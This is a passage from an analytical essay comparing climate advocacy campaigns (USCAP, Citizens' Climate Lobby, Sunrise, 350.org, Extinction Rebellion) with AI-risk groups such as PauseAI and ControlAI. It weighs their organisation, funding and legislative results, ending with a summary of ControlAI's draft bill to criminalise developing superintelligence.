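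Skocpol argues that the bargain constrained environmental groups more than companies. A company could negotiate favourable terms inside USCAP while its trade association lobbied against the bill. The environmental groups had to defend whatever they had agreed to, including free permits for polluters. When their business partners failed to win over Republican senators, the groups had no other way to pressure the Senate.

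The campaign spent heavily on reaching the public. Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection had $80 million to $100 million a year, and Clean Energy Works reportedly sent about 200 organisers into 28 states and spent some $50 million on advertising. But the advertisements were vague, and the organisers mostly staged media events. In a national poll in May 2009, only 24 per cent of respondents said they understood what "cap and trade" meant.

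### Did the bill need local members?

Skocpol argues that the campaign failed because it had no organised supporters across the states and districts who could push Congress to pass the bill. Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013) summarises her complaint as too much deal-making and too little effort to energise a political base. Her main evidence is a comparison with health reform, which the same Congress passed.

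Health Care for America Now, a coalition of unions, consumer groups and community groups, raised $47 million and paid a lead organisation in each state to run local events and lobbying. In January 2010 the Democrats lost their sixtieth Senate seat in a special election, and many wanted to drop the health bill. The coalition's local groups kept pressing House Democrats in their own districts, and gave up their favourite provision, a government-run insurance plan, to help the bill pass. It became law that March. Climate campaigners had no comparable network, and several environmental groups to the left of USCAP were by then attacking the Senate climate drafts as giveaways to polluters.

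The opponents of the climate bill did have local groups. Skocpol counted about 900 groups in the conservative Tea Party movement that met regularly, in all fifty states. In the summer of 2009, the movement's supporters confronted House Democrats at public meetings about Waxman-Markey and health reform. In 2010, its voters and wealthy funders defeated several Republicans in party primaries, including Mike Castle, who had supported cap and trade. Other Republicans then backed away from cap and trade. This is better evidence for the value of local organisation than the health campaign, although the Tea Party only had to block a bill, which is much easier than passing one.

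Skocpol's claim about the health coalition is partly an inference. The Washington insiders she and a colleague interviewed, especially those in the Senate, dismissed the coalition's efforts. She thinks they were wrong, but they had seen the negotiations up close.

Washington environmentalists offered Skocpol other explanations. Many blamed the recession, which made voters worry about jobs and made it easy for opponents to claim the bill would cost a family up to $3,100 a year. Skocpol replies that health reform passed in the same recession. But a bill that raises energy prices is probably harder to sell in a slump than one that helps people pay for insurance. Others blamed Obama for putting health reform first. But the White House had helped win the last votes for Waxman-Markey in the House, and when campaigners asked for more help in the Senate, Obama's chief of staff told them "to get me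 some Republicans."

The filibuster is a stronger explanation. Waxman-Markey passed the House, where a simple majority was enough. The health bill cleared the Senate in December 2009 with exactly 60 votes, all from Democrats and their independent allies. Congress then made the final changes through reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority. The climate bill could not reach 60 votes without Republicans. Skocpol concedes that, given the Senate's rules and the regional split among Democrats, its failure was "quite unsurprising".

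Party polarisation made those Republican votes nearly impossible to get. On the League of Conservation Voters' 100-point scale of environmental voting, the gap between the parties in Congress grew from 29 points in 1990 to 73.5 in 2010. This polarisation is central to Skocpol's account, and she thinks USCAP's leaders should have noticed it. They had some excuse, because leading Republicans and Democrats still agreed in 2008 on what global warming research implied, according to Jaffe (2018).

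The comparison with health reform has a weakness. The health coalition had to keep wavering Democrats behind a cause their party had pursued for decades, whereas a climate network would have had to win over coal-state Democrats, or Republicans who feared a primary challenge. Better local organisation would surely have helped, but it probably would not have produced the missing votes by July 2010.

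For the next attempt, Skocpol recommended a bill that ordinary people could understand. Her model was a 39-page proposal by Senators Maria Cantwell and Susan Collins, under which the government would have sold permits to energy companies and returned most of the money to citizens, about $1,100 a year for a family of four. She thought local groups could rally support for such a payment.

### Citizens' Climate Lobby and its carbon fee

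Citizens' Climate Lobby comes close to what Skocpol recommended. It has more than 350 local chapters supported by a national staff, and it has spent most of its history asking Congress for a carbon fee whose proceeds go back to the public.

One or more volunteer leaders run each chapter and hold regular meetings. Members write to local newspapers, staff tables at farmers' markets and ask mayors, business owners and faith leaders to contact Congress, according to Citizens' Climate Lobby's *What We Do*. They also meet their senators, representative or congressional aides. A volunteer liaison maintains the relationship with each office between meetings. Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Becoming A CCL Liaison* instructs liaisons to send the office brief emails it may find useful, plan agendas with nearby chapters and file notes of every meeting.

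Citizens' Climate Lobby offers new volunteers a monthly online course that mainly prepares them to join a meeting with their member of Congress. It also runs a 15-week programme in which participants attend at least nine training sessions. In January 2026 it added another programme, BRIDGE, on building trust across party lines. The national organisation chooses the policies and the chapters lobby Congress for them, which is similar to the arrangement Wong found in successful human rights groups.

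The volunteers get many meetings with congressional offices. In July 2025 more than 800 of them held over 400 meetings in Washington, according to Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Weekly Briefing* (2025). More than 300 teams signed up for online meetings that November, and on 28 July 2026 volunteers held another 400 or more. Congress has 535 voting members, so the organisation can evidently reach most of them in a year. The number of meetings doesn't show whether contact from constituents changes what legislators do, but researchers have run experiments on that question.

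The group's main bill would have charged producers and importers of coal, oil and gas for the greenhouse gases their fuels release, and distributed the money to the public. A bill needs 218 votes to pass a full House. The 2019 version had 86 House cosponsors, 85 of them Democrats, according to ProPublica's *Energy Innovation and Carbon Dividend Act of 2019* (2019). The 2021 version had 95 but had lost its only Republican, according to ProPublica's *Energy Innovation and Carbon Dividend Act of 2021* (2021). The next version, the *Energy Innovation and Carbon Dividend Act of 2023*, went to three House committees and lapsed when that Congress ended.

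Republican opposition explains part of this failure. Americans for Prosperity, an advocacy group with funding from the Koch brothers, had asked politicians to pledge never to support a climate tax, and Skocpol reports that every member of the House Republican leadership had signed by the start of 2013. A courteous visit from constituents did little to protect a Republican from a primary challenge. In Britain, Friends of the Earth had used postcards to win signatures from most MPs in every party, but those MPs had not made a similar pledge against climate taxes.

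But Democrats did not bring the fee to a vote either when they controlled the House from 2019 to early 2023. Fewer than half of them cosponsored it in 2021. A fee raises prices that voters see every week, while the benefit arrives as a payment they may not connect with the fee. Skocpol had also warned that politicians would dislike returning the money automatically, because that would leave them none to give to favoured industries or spend on other priorities.

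Citizens' Climate Lobby has since widened its agenda, partly to build better relationships in Congress. It added forest management, building efficiency and faster permits for clean energy, then adopted broader policy commitments in early 2026. Its *Weekly Briefing* announced that a dedicated team of volunteers would work on carbon pricing. At the July 2026 lobby day, volunteers talked to Congress about permits and wildfires. Republican partners are easier to find on these subjects, and the shift is a sensible response to years of failure, but most of the chapters' lobbying no longer goes toward the carbon price they spent those years promoting.

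### Sunrise and the Inflation Reduction Act

The Sunrise Movement became famous in November 2018, when young activists held a sit-in at the office of Nancy Pelosi, the incoming Speaker of the House. They demanded a Green New Deal, which would combine public investment, tougher rules for polluters and help for the communities that pollution had harmed most. Waging Nonviolence (2023) credits Sunrise with building "hundreds of hubs" (local chapters) and with combining protest and election work. The Green New Deal resolution that its allies introduced in Congress in 2019 would have had no legal force even if it had passed.

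Congress passed the binding law, the Inflation Reduction Act, in August 2022. It relied mainly on tax credits and spending for clean energy, electric cars and home improvements, and put no general price on carbon dioxide. Raad (2022), then head of the climate policy group Evergreen Action, called it the largest single investment in clean energy in American history and said it would put the country on course to cut pollution by 40 per cent by 2030. Democrats used reconciliation to pass the act through an evenly divided Senate, with the vice-president breaking the tie.

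Climate groups that had worked for the Inflation Reduction Act claimed some of the credit for it. The Sunrise Movement (2022) said the law would not exist without the Green New Deal, though it also called the law a "forced compromise" with oil lobbyists. Sierra Club's *How a Climate Bill Became Law* argues that grassroots environmentalists elected the legislators who made climate a priority. But according to The Nation, the commentator Matt Yglesias wrote that the law owed the Green New Deal "relatively little", because it contained the plan's investments but not its standards or justice measures. The Nation's writer replied that the movement had made Democrats feel they had to pass large federal investment in clean energy.

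The hubs can best claim to have influenced the agenda. Climate was a much higher priority for Democrats in 2021 than ten years earlier, when many avoided the subject, and Sunrise, founded in 2017, had helped to raise it. The idea of subsidies predated Sunrise, since Obama's 2009 stimulus had already paid for green energy, but Sunrise probably helped make the law larger than it would otherwise have been. Nobody can say by how much, because more extreme weather and cheaper solar panels also helped.

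Insiders deserve more credit than activists for the text of the Inflation Reduction Act and the final votes. Every Democratic senator had a veto, and Joe Manchin of West Virginia, a coal state, used his for months. On 27 July 2022, Manchin and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, surprised even their allies by announcing a deal. Olano, in *A behind-the-scenes look at how the Inflation Reduction Act came together*, describes hundreds or perhaps thousands of people who helped write and pass the law out of public view. In a Common Dreams column (2022), an activist complained that pundits overrate insiders but admitted that insiders "seal the deal". Sunrise could shame Manchin in the national press, but as a movement of young progressives, it had little to offer him or threaten him with in West Virginia.

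The law also avoided the two obstacles that had helped defeat Waxman-Markey. It needed 50 senators and the vice-president instead of 60 senators, and it mostly offered people money instead of raising their energy bills. Those differences explain the contrast between 2010 and 2022 at least as well as the growth of local climate groups does.

Reconciliation also made the law easier to undo. In July 2025 Republicans used the same procedure to pass the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It ended the tax credits for buying electric cars that September and those for heat pumps, insulation and rooftop solar panels at the end of the year. Wind and solar farms lost theirs unless developers started building by 4 July 2026 or could finish by the end of 2027. Congress also took back unspent grant money. Supporters had hoped the 2022 law would survive because many of the factories it paid for were in Republican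 districts.

Some of the law survived, including longer-lasting credits for nuclear and geothermal power and for batteries. Citizens' Climate Lobby says in its *Weekly Briefing* that its volunteers helped prevent the worst cuts. They may have, but the industries that receive those credits also lobbied for them.

### 350.org and Extinction Rebellion

350.org, a climate group that began in the United States, had 407 local groups and 164 permanent staff in its 2025 financial year, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). It spent $21.9 million that year but took in $16.9 million, and its net assets fell by half to $4.7 million. Jellema's *Time for Change* (2025) announced in November that the group would cut its global staff by about 30 per cent and work in fewer countries. The group suspended its American programmes and kept three staff in the country, according to E&E News' *Green group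 350.org suspends US operations*.

The American local groups carried on after 350.org ran short of money and suspended its U.S. operations. 350 Seattle's *Response to 350.org Suspending U.S. Operations* (2025) explained that the Seattle group was legally and financially independent, and Bell (2025), in *350 Mass' Work for Climate Justice Will Continue*, said much the same of the Massachusetts group. This independence protected them from 350.org's shortfall. Although they share part of its name, they raise their own money, so they are closer to members of a coalition than to chapters.

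350.org's best-known American success was helping to stop the Keystone XL oil pipeline, which presidents blocked by refusing or revoking a permit rather than through a national statute. In 2025 the group celebrated another step short of national legislation, a call by almost 90 countries for a plan to move away from fossil fuels.

Extinction Rebellion, which began in Britain in 2018, is looser still. Anyone who accepts its principles can act in its name, and its international support office says it does not govern the movement. Crowdfunding for the office fell from about £795,000 in 2022 to £135,000 in 2023, according to Extinction Rebellion's *Financial Year 2023*. *XR Global Support Financial Report 2025* gives the office's income for the year as £221,521. Prospect reported that in Britain the movement ran out of money to pay core volunteers, its national team shrank and it adopted a more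 decentralised structure.

Having no central authority also made it hard to stop a damaging action. In October 2019 a splinter group blocked a commuter train in London, and the bad publicity set off an argument about decentralisation within the movement, according to The Conversation.

Stanford Social Innovation Review credits Extinction Rebellion with pressing the British parliament to declare a climate emergency in May 2019. The declaration had no legal force, but the following month Parliament raised the legally binding 2050 target in the Climate Change Act to net zero. Extinction Rebellion had demanded net zero by 2025. The protests may have made that vote easier, but ministers had asked their official advisers about a tougher target in October 2018, about two weeks before the movement's public launch.

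## PauseAI: a federation of national chapters

PauseAI is more tightly organised than 350.org or Extinction Rebellion. Its local groups have a good deal of freedom, but a central team controls the name and the demand, which is a pause on developing the most powerful AI systems under a binding international treaty. Between 2023 and mid-2026 it spread to more than 15 countries on less than $600,000. Its chapters have organised marches, open letters and meetings with legislators, but they cannot yet claim credit for a statute or an adopted amendment.

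### From a chat server to a charter

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in 2023 on the chat service Discord, and a handful of people came to its first protest that May. The fullest account of its growth is *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a fundraising appeal from about June 2026 by da Rui and PauseAI's chief executive, Fournes. It describes volunteers who started alone in their own countries, handing out leaflets or writing to politicians, and gradually gathered enough people for a national chapter. Some groups folded when one or two people moved away or got busy.

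In those years the national groups ran nearly everything themselves. In a guide for organisers, PauseAI made them responsible for national strategy, lobbying and press work, and most had their own website and legal entity. The central organisation offered small grants, coaching and leaflets. A leadership team of about twenty people set the overall direction, although which members attended varied from meeting to meeting.

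In December 2025 a small paid executive team under Fournes, who had built the French chapter, replaced the group of twenty. Chapter leads and senior volunteers now give advice through a council. PauseAI Global (2026), the international body, then wrote a Federation Charter, whose first version dates from 26 March. Under the charter, a local group is an informal gathering that needs approval from its national chapter or the global organising director to use PauseAI's resources. A chapter is a formally recognised body that has shown it can sustain campaigns and keep a core team together.

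### What the centre keeps

Every chapter adopts the same founding documents, which cover PauseAI's values, mission, public positions, messaging and code of conduct. A chapter can add to these documents but may not contradict them. Chapters decide almost everything else, including which politicians to approach and what events to hold. They are also supposed to raise their own money.

The central team keeps three main powers. It licenses the name to each chapter and can revoke the licence. It handles important press requests, which chapters must pass to its communications director. It also plans to own the web domains and social media accounts that chapters use, so that it can take them back, but it had not finished this by mid-2026.

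This is close to the arrangement that Wong found in the most successful human rights groups. The office of the 1980s freeze campaign could not list its groups, whereas PauseAI could in principle stop a chapter from using its name. But if the French chapter defied the centre, expelling it would mean losing PauseAI's strongest national group.

da Rui and Fournes give several reasons for choosing a federation. They think a purely top-down organisation is expensive and has no grassroots legitimacy, while a purely bottom-up one loses coherence and is easy for outsiders to capture. A federation can also grow without the centre hiring everyone, because organisers train other organisers. In Germany, for example, a full-time volunteer travels to a new city, helps local people hand out leaflets and run a first event, and then brings the new group into a monthly call. And since a treaty needs several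 governments to move together, PauseAI wants chapters that can press them at the same time.

The appeal also draws on research by the sociologist Doug McAdam into Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in Mississippi in 1964. All the applicants believed in the cause, but those who went were mainly distinguished from those who dropped out by knowing other participants and having organised before. This is a good argument for local groups, but it doesn't settle how much control a central office should have over them. The 2025 reform moved decisions from a large group of volunteers to a few staff, so Karpf's warning that volunteers without a say lose commitment applies here too.

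### PauseAI US is a separate body

The federation has no chapter in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are. PauseAI US, run by Holly Elmore, is a separate legal entity with its own leaders and approach. It trains local leaders to hold events, collect petition signatures and set up meetings between constituents and their representatives. It reports more than 50 local groups in 25 states, 194 meetings with lawmakers and over 5,000 calls and emails.

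PauseAI US had three employees in mid-2026. One of them said its top priority was getting volunteers to meet with congressional offices in their home districts. Citizens' Climate Lobby uses a similar method, and its volunteers held more than twice as many meetings in July 2025 alone.

The shared name causes trouble. In the discussion under the 2026 appeal, a critic objected to Elmore's social media posts about people who work at AI companies or cooperate with them, which he considered unfair personal attacks. He said both organisations had refused his request to stand up against the attacks. Elmore's colleague defended telling people that it is morally wrong to join such companies. Another reader pointed out that the public will judge each PauseAI by what the other does, whatever their legal status. PauseAI US uses the federation's name in the country that matters most, but because it is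 independent, the charter gives the federation no obvious way to discipline it.

### Why would a convinced legislator do nothing?

PauseAI's case for chapters depends on a claim about legislators' incentives, which da Rui and Fournes illustrate with an imaginary member of the European Parliament:

1. A policy expert briefs her well, and she comes away privately convinced that frontier AI could cause a catastrophe.
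2. She does nothing. Acting would mean a fight with an industry that her own government is courting, and her voters write to her about other things.
3. PauseAI's members and supporters contact her steadily for six months, and she realises that some voters will remember the issue at the next election.
4. The same briefing now leads to action, because she can defend it to her colleagues and no longer expects to pay for it politically.
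5. Once this has happened in enough countries, governments can agree on a treaty, probably after some alarming event creates a brief opening.

Fournes, who used to work in finance, compares legislators to fund managers, who can blame the market when everyone loses money but lose clients when they alone do. A legislator who speaks out early about AI takes a similar risk by acting alone, and a visible movement is meant to reduce that risk.

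The appeal's one real example comes from a conference that PauseAI held in the European Parliament in February 2026, where Saskia Bricmont, a Belgian MEP, agreed with PauseAI's position but asked for more public support. Gordon Brown gave British climate campaigners much the same advice before they won their law. But a request for public support can be a polite way of putting campaigners off, and PauseAI is the only source for the conversation with Bricmont.

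Volunteers' experiences in Australia fit the second step. A politician's aide told one volunteer that no constituent had ever raised AI with the office. In Tasmania, an MP offered a meeting in response to a single letter. If politicians hear this little about AI from constituents, they could well notice a few dozen letters.

The fourth step is the weak one, because a legislator can respond to the public with a speech or a signature and still vote against a costly law. In 1983, for example, the US House backed both the nuclear freeze and the MX missile.

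Governments can also act without any such pressure. A reader who largely supported PauseAI mentioned the recent US ban on Fable, an Anthropic AI model, which no visible public campaign had demanded. Fournes conceded that policymakers sometimes act without a constituency, but argued that a lasting pause coordinated between countries needs one, because one executive can undo another's decision overnight. He is probably right that lasting policy needs a constituency, though having one did not save the American climate law of 2022 from repeal.

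### Activity and legislative effect

PauseAI and its chapters have done a lot with little money:

| Who | What they did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve chapters, early 2026 | Ran a joint campaign around an AI summit in India, with thousands of emails to representatives in 14 countries | No reported change in law |
| PauseAI France | Gained more than 100 paying members, sent an estimated 1,000 emails to decision-makers and sought AI safety pledges from candidates in local elections | Some pledges and national press coverage |
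| PauseAI Germany | Briefed over 40 members of the Bundestag and got 152 professors to sign a call for "red lines" on AI | National press coverage |
| PauseAI UK, August 2025 | Got more than 60 politicians to sign an open letter criticising Google DeepMind | Coverage in TIME, and possibly a change in the company's conduct |
| PauseAI UK, December 2025 | Proposed and helped to organise a parliamentary debate on AI safety, sent a memo to all MPs and drafted some speeches | A debate with no legal effect |
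| PauseAI UK, 2026 | Drafted amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | One MP tabled one of them |
| PauseAI Global, February 2026 | Held the Brussels conference, which eight members of the European Parliament attended | A suggestion from one of the AI Act's lead negotiators |

The British amendment came closest to binding law. One of the chapter's proposals would have had reports of cyberattacks that use AI in new ways sent to the government's AI Security Institute. Iqbal Mohamed, an MP who had used the chapter's notes in the December debate, tabled one of the chapter's amendments, but another MP who had used the notes did not. There is no sign that Parliament adopted the amendment, and tabling one commits only the MP who does it. A duty to report cyberattacks would also have fallen far short of a pause.

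Da Rui and Fournes's list of achievements doesn't include a statute or adopted amendment either. Because they were asking for money, they are very unlikely to have left one out.

The Brussels suggestion came from Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament. He proposed extending the code of practice for general-purpose AI towards conditional restrictions on development once systems pass certain capability thresholds. This is much closer to what PauseAI wants than anything the British chapter has won, but so far it is one politician's idea.

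The letter to Google DeepMind may have influenced the company's conduct without legislation. The company had not given the AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it, but a couple of months after the letter, it gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The timing is consistent with the letter having had an effect, though Google may have planned this anyway.

Some of the activity was also smaller than it sounds. When PauseAI UK screened a documentary about a Californian AI bill in Parliament, two MPs, one member of the House of Lords and four or five staff attended. The 40 German legislators are about 6 per cent of the Bundestag.

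PauseAI UK would struggle to repeat Friends of the Earth's postcard campaign. In early 2026 it had perhaps 100 volunteers nationwide who would reliably turn up when asked, and about 20 who gave more than three hours a month to work behind the scenes. PauseAI's new emailing tool, which lets supporters contact a representative in under a minute, might make up some of the difference. But legislators probably give such emails less weight than postcards.

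### Will the movement drift?

Many people dislike AI for reasons unrelated to superintelligence, and a movement that recruits them may end up with different demands. A director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other grievances with AI. Da Rui and Fournes reply that the founding documents and the licence exist to keep the movement's aims from drifting, and that a movement built around one precise demand is hard to divert. They and their supporters also argue that people will express their anger about AI anyway, so it is better to have an organisation that directs it towards catastrophic risks.

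The London march of 28 February 2026 shows how hard this is. PauseAI (2026) put the turnout at more than 300 and called the march the largest protest ever to focus on AI. PauseAI UK organised it with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with AI's existing harms, and each brought about half of the marchers. Fournes told the crowd, "We do not agree on everything," as reported in Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*

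According to da Rui and Fournes, people who joined the march because of present-day harms came to the demand for a pause on their own, in a discussion afterwards. A participant who supports PauseAI disputed this, recalling that each table had only listed its concerns and that the organisers had agreed on the demand beforehand. She also complained that PauseAI's own speaker had not mentioned extinction. The marchers asked the chief executives of AI companies to support a pause publicly, so the march put little direct pressure on Parliament.

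A related worry is that AI companies will exploit the public mood to get rules that protect them from competitors. PauseAI again answers that its demand is too specific to twist easily. One of its defenders added that companies can capture any regulation, whether or not a movement asked for it, which seems right.

### Too slow, and in the wrong countries?

PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, estimates that attendance at its protests doubles about every seven months. He calls this very rough, since turnout depends heavily on how much work the organisers put in and the February march was a joint event. At that pace, its protests would reach 25,000 people, the size of the 2006 climate rally in Trafalgar Square, by about 2029. That could be too late by the reasoning of PauseAI's leaders, who expect superintelligence within a few years.

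They reply that growth will be uneven. A frightening AI accident could quickly bring in huge numbers of people, but only an existing organisation could turn that influx into political pressure. Fournes is more than 80 per cent confident that, with ten times its resources, PauseAI could build a large and effective movement in under two years. Miller is more cautious. He gave PauseAI UK about a 20 per cent chance with the staff it had, and about a 50 per cent chance with ten staff, of reaching 10,000 dedicated volunteers before AI transforms society. Both were raising money when they made these guesses.

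Location may be a bigger problem than speed. One reader who liked PauseAI's strategy had not donated because the federation does not operate in the United States or China. He guessed that a treaty was three times more likely to go through if American rather than Australian policymakers started it, but admitted he had no evidence for the number. PauseAI's supporters answered that smaller countries can press both powers and offer them a way to agree without appearing to give in. The federation hopes to build chapters in Asia but had none there in mid-2026.

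### The money after October 2026

Grassroots AI groups run on very small sums. PauseAI tried to raise €21,000 to pay at least ten volunteers €175 a month throughout 2026, and it has given more than €40,000 in small grants to volunteers' projects. Fournes says that ControlAI's budget is about ten times larger than PauseAI's. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, spent $17 million in 2024. Elmore explained in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* that many common charitable funders exclude her organisation because its work is political.

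In mid-2026 da Rui and Fournes warned that PauseAI's money would run out in October. It needed $300,000 a year to keep its executive team, about $1 million to grow as planned and about $3.5 million to add paid campaigns and many more organisers. PauseAI then told supporters that a new donation should fund it for another two months, until about December. If fundraising failed, it would go back to relying on volunteers.

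PauseAI did not shut down in October. Around 1,000 people came to its rally on 21 November, which the group described as its largest yet (Mills, 2026, *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*). Its growth was somewhat faster than Miller's estimate implies. But volunteers can organise a rally without a paid team, so the turnout is weak evidence that PauseAI's finances have recovered.

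The chapters' finances vary. PauseAI France pays its own staff, and PauseAI Australia says its volunteers would carry on without the global body. The British chapter costs about £100,000 a year, and the global body could pay for it only until the end of June 2026. In a mid-2026 appeal, PauseAI UK said it had enough money left for around three months at its lowest level of spending.

Like the local 350 groups, some chapters could therefore outlive the central office. Without staff, the centre would still own PauseAI's name, but it would have little to offer chapters in return for obedience and nobody to check what they said.

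### The Freeze AI walkout

In the United States, a coalition called Irreplaceable tried a quicker method. The nonprofit, whose founders include climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and national unions, launched in August 2026 to win federal AI legislation. On 20 October it held a national walkout to "Freeze AI". KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported that activists rallied across 50 cities and college campuses. They demanded a halt to AI development so that the public and Congress could set rules for it.

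Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI · October 20* names 22 partner organisations, including the Sunrise Movement, Food & Water Watch, Public Citizen, Women's March, National Nurses United and a few groups that work on AI, such as Stop the AI Race. Neither PauseAI nor PauseAI US is on the list. A partnership would not have been easy, because PauseAI's leaders want allies from across the political mainstream and are wary of general anti-AI feeling, while many of Irreplaceable's partners are on the American left.

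In two months, Irreplaceable used organisations that already had members to reach about as many places as PauseAI US has local groups. Only about two dozen people came to the rally outside OpenAI's San Francisco office. If every site had drawn that many, the national total would have been roughly 1,200, though other cities may have done much better.

The coalition's demand was also looser than PauseAI's. Some of the San Francisco protesters carried signs about data centres' water use, a complaint Congress could address without slowing AI development. A PauseAI chapter could lose its licence for campaigning mainly about water, whereas any of Irreplaceable's partners can accept a law on data centres as a victory and stop campaigning.

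## ControlAI and the bills to ban superintelligence

PauseAI's British chapter persuaded one MP to table an amendment. ControlAI has no chapters, but its staff drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which an MP introduced in September 2026. Two weeks later, Sanders and Casar proposed their own ban in Washington. By early December, neither bill had advanced beyond introduction.

### From a cold email to a signature

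ControlAI has a clearly centralized structure. It had between nine and fifteen employees during 2025 and early 2026, and about three of them worked on British politicians. They had no contacts in Parliament when they started in December 2024, so they wrote to legislators who had never heard of them. When a politician replied, they gave a briefing on the risk of human extinction from superintelligence, then asked the politician to sign a public statement. Staff later asked signatories to speak out, secure a debate or propose legislation.

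Andrea Miotti (2026), who founded and runs ControlAI, says that most decision-makers do not know about the risk of superintelligence, and that no country will take on the burden of preventing it until they do.

By 5 May 2026 the British team had held more than 160 meetings and collected 125 signatures, lgonza reports. Of the signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About 48.5 per cent of the politicians the team met who did not already support the campaign signed after the meeting. Even if all 160 meetings had been with different, undecided politicians, that rate would have produced only about 78 signatures, so dozens of the 125 probably signed by email or before their meeting began.

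ControlAI wants a ban on superintelligence, but the statement does not mention one. It describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security and calls for the government to deliver on its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Signing it is much easier for a Labour MP than voting to shut down a line of research, because the MP is asking a Labour government to do what it had already said it would do.

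ControlAI also has a mailing list of more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain, and gives them tools for writing to politicians. The British subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails by May, which lgonza credits with only five to ten signatures, or at least 1,000 emails per signature. Friends of the Earth usually needed about 200 postcards to get an MP to sign its climate motion. This comparison may slightly understate the emails' effect, since some may have helped staff get meetings that then produced signatures.

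Recruitment seems to have slowed. ControlAI passed 100 supporters in December 2025, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*, and added about 25 in the next five months. In an article supporting the bill, Sobel, the Labour MP who introduced it, still put the coalition at "over 125". The number may be out of date, staff may have moved from collecting signatures to promoting legislation, or the politicians who were easiest to persuade may have signed first.

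### One employee per country

ControlAI has tried the same method abroad with even fewer people. In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. Parliamentary committees then held hearings where Miotti and a colleague testified, as did Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI risk. ControlAI has since started a Canadian campaign to prohibit superintelligence. It also has one employee briefing legislators in Germany.

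In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress and aides in more than 90 congressional offices over roughly nine months. Aides matter because they advise on votes and draft bills, but meeting an aide is not the same as meeting a legislator. By March 2026, Andrea counted 279 lawmakers briefed across all countries.

The American mailing list is much larger than the British one. By January 2026, more than 30,000 people had used ControlAI's tools to send over 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers. If the British total was near 10,000, most of these messages must have gone to American lawmakers.

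### Was the British campaign unusually fast?

lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI's British outreach with eight other campaigns and called it "among the fastest and most resource-efficient" in recent British political history. They looked at how many politicians each campaign recruited, how long this took and how many staff worked on it. They also rated how much each campaign asked of politicians and how new its subject was.

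Several of the eight are poor comparisons. Greenpeace's Climate Vote collected pledges from voters, and a Palestine Solidarity Campaign pledge recruited local councillors. Results UK, an advocacy charity, had been working for 40 years when it counted the members of the parliamentary groups it supports. Two others were networks of Conservative MPs, one founded by party insiders and the other run by the MPs themselves.

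The remaining three, like ControlAI, asked members of Parliament to sign a particular demand. They are the Big Ask, Zero Hour (which promotes a Climate and Nature Bill) and the People's Pledge (which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union). The table below uses the study's figures to recalculate how quickly each campaign gathered signatures. It leaves out ControlAI's signatories in the devolved legislatures and, for the Big Ask, counts only the 18 months in which it gathered its 412 signatures.

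| Campaign | Westminster signatures | Months | Signatures per month | Per month for each parliamentary staff member | National law that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 93 | 16 | 6 | 1.9 | None so far |
| Zero Hour | 246 | About 66 | 4 | 1.9 to 3.7 | None so far |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 12 | 7 | 1.5 to 2.4 | European Union Referendum Act 2015 |
| Big Ask | 412 | 18 | 23 | 1.1 to 2.3 | Climate Change Act 2008 |

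On these figures ControlAI did respectably but not exceptionally. The study's table makes the Big Ask look slower because it spreads the 412 signatures over three and a half years, including two years after the campaign had collected them. The study also gives ControlAI's reach as 8.9 per cent of all parliamentarians, against 6.8 per cent of councillors for the Palestine pledge. The 8.9 per cent can be reproduced only by dividing all 125 signatories, including 32 from the devolved legislatures, by the roughly 1,400 members of the two Westminster houses. Without those 32, the share is about 6.6 per cent.

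In ControlAI's favour, its staff were raising a subject that few politicians had heard of, while the climate and Europe campaigns were working on familiar ones. Zero Hour and the Big Ask also had thousands of volunteers and supporters who aren't included in a count of staff. Signing a parliamentary motion, as MPs did for the Big Ask, commits a politician to very little. But the paper's "high" rating for ControlAI's request is generous, because the statement repeats a government promise.

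The study discloses its authors' ties to ControlAI. They belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and has some ControlAI staff among its founders and members. ControlAI supplied much of the data and had the chance to comment on a draft. The study ends by recommending that donors give ControlAI more money.

A bigger problem is that the study measures signatures, which are a weak guide to whether a bill will become law. Zero Hour had more than twice as many supporters at Westminster, but its bill did not pass. The Big Ask won its law after the leader of the opposition adopted the proposal and ministers felt they had to compete. ControlAI has briefed the prime minister's office but has poor access to the people who decide on government bills. lgonza counted at least 530 documented meetings between ministers and AI companies or their allies from late 2024 to the end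 of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

### What the draft would make a crime

ControlAI wrote its bill with Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, as it explains in *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The published text, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as any AI system that could seriously damage Britain's security because it can overpower, evade or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. A narrow hacking system that could disable police networks might qualify, though few people would call it superintelligent.

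Nobody could safely wait for such a system to exist before acting, so the draft also regulates what it calls precursors:

| Precursor | What the draft includes | What the draft requires |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Compute, with power to add others | Designated suppliers must record who uses it, how much and for what purpose |
| Skills | Hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, all without meaningful human direction | Developers must take precautions against significant improvements |
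| Accelerants | AI systems that carry out AI research largely on their own | An outright ban |

An individual who deliberately or recklessly develops superintelligence could face life in prison. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, with further daily fines if it continued. The court would normally have to order the destruction of the models, data and hardware involved. The same penalties would apply to deliberate work on AI systems that do their own AI research. Neither good intentions nor compliance with a voluntary safety code would be a defence.

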